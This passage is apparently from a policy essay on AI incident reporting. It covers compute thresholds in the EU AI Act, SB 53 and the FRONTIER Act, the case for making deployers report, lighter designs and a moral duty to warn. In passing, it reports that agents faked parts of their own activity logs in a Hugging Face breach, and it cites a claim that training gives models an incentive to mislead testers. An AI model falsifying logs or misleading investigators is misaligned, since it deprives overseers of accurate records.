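LawAI argues that legislators have to set some threshold, that any threshold will become obsolete, and that a law's definitions should therefore be quick and easy to update. The EU comes closest to this. The Center for Data Innovation notes that Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the thresholds by a delegated act (a rule the Commission makes under powers granted by the Act) and specifically mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware. The Commission could therefore raise or lower the 10^25 figure without a new law. It can also designate individual models below the threshold.

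California's system is slower because the Department of Technology's yearly review can only lead to recommendations. Under an earlier version of SB 53, according to CSIS, the attorney general would have proposed rules for smaller developers if they might create substantial catastrophic risk. The legislature would have had to approve the rules, but it dropped the idea before passing the bill.

The FRONTIER Act would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them, which is more power than California's department has. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years, decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule was published.

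If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that required 10^26 operations when the bill became law would require only about 1.1×10^25 at a review two years later. The Under Secretary could only note this in the published decision. King argues that Congress should at least allow changes in both directions, because progress in AI may not always depend on larger training runs.

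The reviews might also be late. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill provides no funding or special hiring powers for the Under Secretary's office, whereas an earlier draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, which would have had most of the same responsibilities.

Khan warns that a regulator free to update its own standards is always open to influence from the companies with the most technical expertise. Public consultation, which the FRONTIER Act would require for changes to the thresholds, reduces this risk but takes time. If Epoch's best guess of tenfold progress a year is right, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by more than two-thirds during a six-month consultation.

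## Arguments for and against a duty on companies that only use AI

Few AI laws require companies that only use AI to report accidents, and in many countries nobody has to report them. The survey *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that half of the twenty jurisdictions did not require anyone to report serious AI incidents.

In October 2026, Matias and Zhang argued that New York needs incident reporting across the whole supply chain between a model and its users. This would presumably cover companies that modify, host or deploy models, as well as software firms. Matias and Zhang also want common standards for reports and infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, so their proposal could combine compulsory and voluntary reporting.

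The argument for a legal duty on deployers has four premises:

1. Deployers often see harm before developers do.
2. Developers can't see how people use open-weight models.
3. Authorities can act only on incidents they hear about.
4. Voluntary reporting leaves large gaps.

If all four are true, a law that binds only developers will miss serious incidents that deployers could have reported. Whether the law should bind deployers also depends on how much of a burden the duty would be and whether a lighter requirement would work just as well.

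### Deployers often see harm first

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents, points out that deployers observe how a system performs in practice. Their records may therefore reveal failures that the provider's tests missed.

Automated monitoring doesn't remove the need for reports from companies that use AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Some of those people may have worked for the cloud companies, though, so the figure doesn't show how many incidents customers reported.

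Sidhu and colleagues note that deployers, like providers, may be unable to detect an incident whose effects are spread across many people. Sometimes the only sign is a complaint from someone affected.

Organizations can overlook harm on their own premises. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), a report by the inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG), found that hospitals had failed to record half of the harm to hospitalized patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. In many cases, staff didn't consider the event to be harm or said that recording it wasn't standard practice. The share missed was down from 86% in the office's 2012 report, according to TechTarget.

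Hospitals have trained staff and long experience of recording errors, and a landlord usually has neither. Even with a duty to report, deployers would therefore probably report only a fraction of incidents, especially at first. But the argument for a duty requires only that deployers see some serious incidents that nobody else would report, and it is hard to deny that they do.

### Developers can't see how people use open-weight models

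Matias and Zhang base their supply-chain proposal on this premise. When a company runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the developer receives no logs and may not know the company exists.

When Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, she anticipated a related problem, that a developer might have to report on a model that an unaffiliated company had modified. Her memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), would allow the report to describe the developer's limitations. Even an honest report of this kind could contain almost no useful information.

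The premise doesn't apply to models that developers run on their own servers, because those developers can search their logs after a complaint. However, the logs would record only that an agent had shut off a boiler, not that a tenant had fallen ill.

Matias and Zhang give another reason to want evidence from outside the developer. They argue that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimize this. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs. A deployer may have records that an agent can't alter, such as readings from a separate thermometer.

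Extending the duty to companies that only use AI wouldn't reach everyone who runs an open-weight model, because a regulator may not know which small firms have downloaded one. The developer can't recall downloaded copies, though a report could lead it to warn other users or fix the next version.

### Authorities can act only on what they hear about

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses incident reports to identify attackers' campaigns and warn potential targets. One of its officials, quoted by Mascellino, said that when one organization detects an attack, this helps protect others.

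Some evidence suggests that compulsory reporting reduces harm. Wei and Heim cite a study of US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. These laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because they deterred careless security. The finding is relevant to deployers because breach laws apply to the company that held the data, whether or not it wrote the software that failed.

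But an authority can have plenty of information and still fail to act. After the 2025 midair collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that commercial planes and helicopters had come close to each other there 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, according to the radio station WFDD. In 85 of those cases, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

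The NTSB found that the probable cause of the collision included the aviation regulator's failure to regularly review helicopter routes and the available data. The NTSB (2026) also criticized the regulator and the US Army for not proactively sharing and analysing data. An extra reporter would have made little difference, because the regulator wasn't making good use of the data it already had.

An AI regulator with thousands of reports and few analysts could make the same mistake. The Frontier Model Forum is right that a reporting mandate doesn't create the capacity to respond, so a wider duty would need money for analysis.

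### Voluntary reporting leaves gaps

The best-known voluntary reporting scheme, the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, works well. Wei and Heim report that it has received more than two million reports since 1975. It is run by NASA rather than the aviation regulator, which generally can't use the reports to punish the people who file them.

The US railroad regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, partly because AI companies compete fiercely and partly because many more industries would have to take part. Labour unions also help run some of the aviation regulator's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions.

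*Patient safety in primary care* cites a medical study in which voluntary reporting missed 90% of adverse events.

A legal duty helps, but less than one might hope. In *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, HHS OIG examined 94 harm events that hospitals had already recorded internally:

| | Events | Reported to an outside body | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law or programme rules required a report | 15 | 5 | 33% |
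| Reporting was voluntary | 79 | 7 | 9% |

Hospitals were almost four times as likely to report an event when they had to. The sample is small, and the events they had to report may have been more serious, which could explain part of the difference. Even with a duty, hospitals failed to report two-thirds of the events they knew about.

Making reporting easy may matter as much as making it compulsory. *Registration of catheter-related complications in adverse events reporting systems* compares an English hospital, where routine reporting identified only 5% of adverse events, with Dutch surgery, where staff register complications as part of their daily work and capture 85% of serious ones. The two systems covered different events, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a landlord would be much more likely to report a fault if they could do it from the screen that controls the heating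 than if they had to find a government form.

### What deployers can't do, and what a duty would cost them

Critics of a duty on deployers can reply that only the developer can diagnose and repair a model. The landlord knows that the agent shut off the boiler but can't tell whether the cause was the model, the software firm's code or the list of empty buildings. A regulator might learn very little from thousands of reports that "the AI did something wrong". Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database are ones that manufacturers file because the law requires them to, which suggests that a reporting system can work mainly through manufacturers.

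But manufacturers need to hear about failures before they can report them, and hospitals have a legal duty to tell manufacturers about serious injuries. A first notice could give the time, the product and the harm, and leave the supplier to find the cause. The Forum's warning against deadlines that assume a finished investigation is a good reason to keep the first notice short, but not to exempt deployers.

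The cost to small firms is harder to dismiss. The closest comparison is CIRCIA, the 2022 US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, whose reporting rule is not yet final. CISA estimated that the proposed rule would cover 316,244 organizations and that 310,855 of them, or 98%, would be small, as the technology news site CRN reported. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA expected 210,525 reports over 11 years, at a cost of $1.4 billion to industry and $1.2 billion to the government. The average cost to each organization would be

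$1.4 billion ÷ 316,244 ≈ $4,400 over 11 years,

or about $400 a year. This is affordable for most businesses, but much of it would go on learning the rules and keeping records, so firms that never had an incident would have to pay too. A duty on every company that uses AI would cover far more organizations than CIRCIA. It would also be harder to follow, because a shop may not know that a product contains AI or that AI caused the harm.

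Most of this cost would disappear if the duty applied only after someone suffered serious harm. A café whose chatbot gave the wrong opening hours would have no reports to file or records to keep. The café would still need to know that the duty existed, as it does with the duty to report workplace accidents.

### Too many reports

A broad duty could produce more reports than anyone can use. Near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events, according to one estimate Wei and Heim cite. In a hospital study they also cite, less than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. If AI incidents were similar, limiting the duty to major harm would remove more than 99% of the reports. It would also remove many early warnings, so Wei and Heim want a channel for reporting near misses, though it could be voluntary.

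Two companies might also report the same event, or one company might have to report it several times. Wei and Heim count at least 45 US federal requirements to report cyber incidents across 22 agencies, some of which overlap. CIRCIA exempts a company that has already sent a substantially similar report to another federal agency, but Covington notes that CISA's proposed rule did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

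Duplicate reports can be useful, because a second report may add details, but they take effort to file. A single form could reduce that effort. The US Coast Guard already runs one contact point for oil spills, rail accidents and other emergencies, and passes each report to the right agency. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) proposed a single web form for CIRCIA reports. A shared AI form could let the developer and deployer add to one case file.

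### Reports as evidence in lawsuits

A deployer that reports an injury creates a document that the victim's lawyer could use in a lawsuit. The deployer is also easier to sue than the developer, since the victim usually knows the landlord or hospital but not the company that trained the model. Wei and Heim found that people and companies commonly name fear of liability as a top reason for not reporting. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Companies that expect a lawsuit may also keep fewer records, so a reporting duty could leave less evidence for everyone.

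Lawmakers can reduce this problem by limiting how a report can be used against the company that files it, while leaving the company liable for its conduct. Under the proposed CIRCIA rule, other government bodies generally couldn't use information "obtained solely through a CIRCIA Report" in enforcement, according to Cooley's *CISA Opens Notice and Comment Process on CIRCIA Draft Regulations*. Because of the word "solely", an agency that learned the same facts elsewhere could still use them. Under a similar rule for AI, the tenant couldn't use the landlord's report in court but could still use the agent's logs and her medical records.

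### Whether existing rules are enough

Sector rules already cover many of the most serious harms, including deaths involving medical devices and crashes of driverless vehicles. A critic could therefore argue that governments should improve those rules instead of creating a new duty. Adding a question about AI to existing accident forms would cost little and would show regulators many cases they now miss.

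This is a good argument against making hospitals and car operators report twice. But it doesn't apply to the tenant's case, because no sector rule requires a report when a heating agent injures a customer. A new duty could be limited to cases like hers, where a serious injury would otherwise go unreported.

### Lighter designs

Lawmakers could also choose something less than a general duty. The designs differ in who would learn about the boiler accident:

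| Design | Would the software firm learn of it? | Would an authority learn of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to tell the supplier only | Yes | Only if the firm passes it on |
| Contract clause | If the contract has one and the landlord follows it | Only if the firm passes it on |
| Public reporting channel | Not necessarily | If the landlord or tenant chooses to report |
| Duty to report on large deployers only | Not unless the law also requires it | If the landlord is large enough |
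| Duty to report on hosts of open-weight models | Not unless the law also requires it | If the host hears of the accident |
| Legal protection for voluntary reports | More likely than now | More likely than now |

Telling the supplier fits what people already do. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency only 10%. But a supplier with no reporting duty of its own may not pass the information on, and it has a commercial reason to keep quiet.

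The EU's supplier-first rule avoids this by also requiring a notice to the authority. *The Law of Stop* recommends sending both notices at the same time. This would give a supplier less opportunity to persuade its customer that nothing reportable had happened, and it would add almost no burden for the customer.

Contract clauses would be even easier to adopt because they need no new law. Covington advises companies to add clauses requiring suppliers to notify customers promptly of incidents, and to do so before CIRCIA's reporting rule takes effect. AI suppliers would instead need clauses requiring customers to notify them. A supplier that writes the terms could easily include such a clause, but it could just as easily forbid the customer to discuss faults with anyone else. A company that downloads an open-weight model may have no contract that anyone will enforce.

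A public channel would let the tenant report as well as the landlord, but the form has to suit the people who use it. Under New York's law, as described in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a report must indicate whether the incident was associated with a developer's internal use of a frontier model, which a tenant can't know. Sidhu and colleagues note that there has been little work on helping people with limited technical knowledge to report.

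Limiting the duty to large deployers would spare the firms least able to afford it, but a company's size is a poor measure of how much harm its AI could do. A landlord with forty buildings could be a small business, while a huge retailer might use AI only to write product descriptions. According to Covington, many participants at CISA's hearings on CIRCIA wanted to drop the size test, although they wanted to do so to cover fewer companies.

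Any limit on the duty also has to be clear. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies failed to report thefts in which the attackers had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%, according to a study cited by Wei and Heim. A limit based on the severity of the harm would probably be harder to evade than one based on whether the AI was "advanced".

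A duty on hosts of open-weight models would have to distinguish platforms that offer models for download from cloud companies that run them. A download platform doesn't see what happens after the download. A cloud company could see more, but only by reading its customers' traffic, which would be a serious intrusion for a modest benefit. A reasonable duty would cover only what a host actually learns. If several users complained that a model had caused injuries, the host would have to tell the authority and put a notice on the model's page.

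Legal protection, including the safe harbours that GovAI wants to test, makes reporting safer but does not require it. The railroad scheme shows that protection alone may not be enough. It probably works best alongside a duty, where it removes a reason for companies to hide incidents they must report.

The evidence best supports requiring deployers to report only when they know that an AI system has probably contributed to a death or serious injury and no other rule requires a report. The deployer would send the same short notice to the supplier and the authority, and the law would bar its use in court. Reporting near misses could remain voluntary. Discrimination is harder to cover this way because a single case may look minor, so it may need a separate rule for patterns like the one at the hotel chain.

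### A moral duty to warn

A company with no legal duty to report may still have a moral duty to warn people it knows are in danger. It owes the warning to those people, not to the government, so reporting to an authority doesn't fulfil the duty if the authority won't pass the warning on in time.

The duty is clearest towards the landlord's own tenants. The landlord put the agent in charge of the heating and benefits from the savings, while the tenants had no say. If the landlord knows the agent may shut off another boiler and does nothing, it exposes the tenants to a danger it created. It should warn them and also take the agent off the boilers, because a tenant who knows the heating may fail can still freeze.

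The landlord didn't create the danger to tenants in other companies' buildings, so any duty to them is a duty to help strangers. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people ought to prevent something very bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Many philosophers think this principle is too demanding, but even a much weaker one would require the landlord to send an email that takes ten minutes and could save a life.

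The email should normally go to the software firm, which knows who its customers are. If the firm ignores it and the agent keeps running elsewhere, the landlord should tell an authority or any other customers it can identify. The landlord doesn't have to investigate the fault or track down every customer, because that would take much more work and others can do it better.

A company doesn't need to be certain before it warns anyone. Hugging Face told its users to replace their access tokens before it knew whose model had attacked it, and the warning was useful because users could act on it immediately. But false alarms can do harm. If a hospital publicly condemned a scan-reading tool after it missed one bleed, other hospitals might switch off a tool that catches bleeds their doctors would miss. A company with only a weak suspicion has reason to ask the supplier about it, and if it has strong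 evidence of a serious danger, it has reason to warn the people exposed. If attackers could exploit the fault, the warning should tell people how to protect themselves without explaining how the attack works.

The same reasoning applies to a platform that hosts models. If it knows a model is dangerous, it has a strong duty to put a warning where every new user will see it, because doing so costs almost nothing. Its duty to test every model it hosts is much weaker, because testing could be enormously expensive and would still miss many faults.

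Fear of a lawsuit is a poor reason for a company not to warn people it has put at risk. If the company is liable for an injury, it owes compensation whether or not it warns anyone, and keeping quiet may lead to more injuries. A small firm that a false accusation could ruin has a better reason to check its facts first, but checking might justify a delay of hours or days, not months. A company also cannot avoid the duty by choosing not to look for failures. If it lets an agent control something that people's safety depends on, it should monitor the agent closely enough to notice when it fails.
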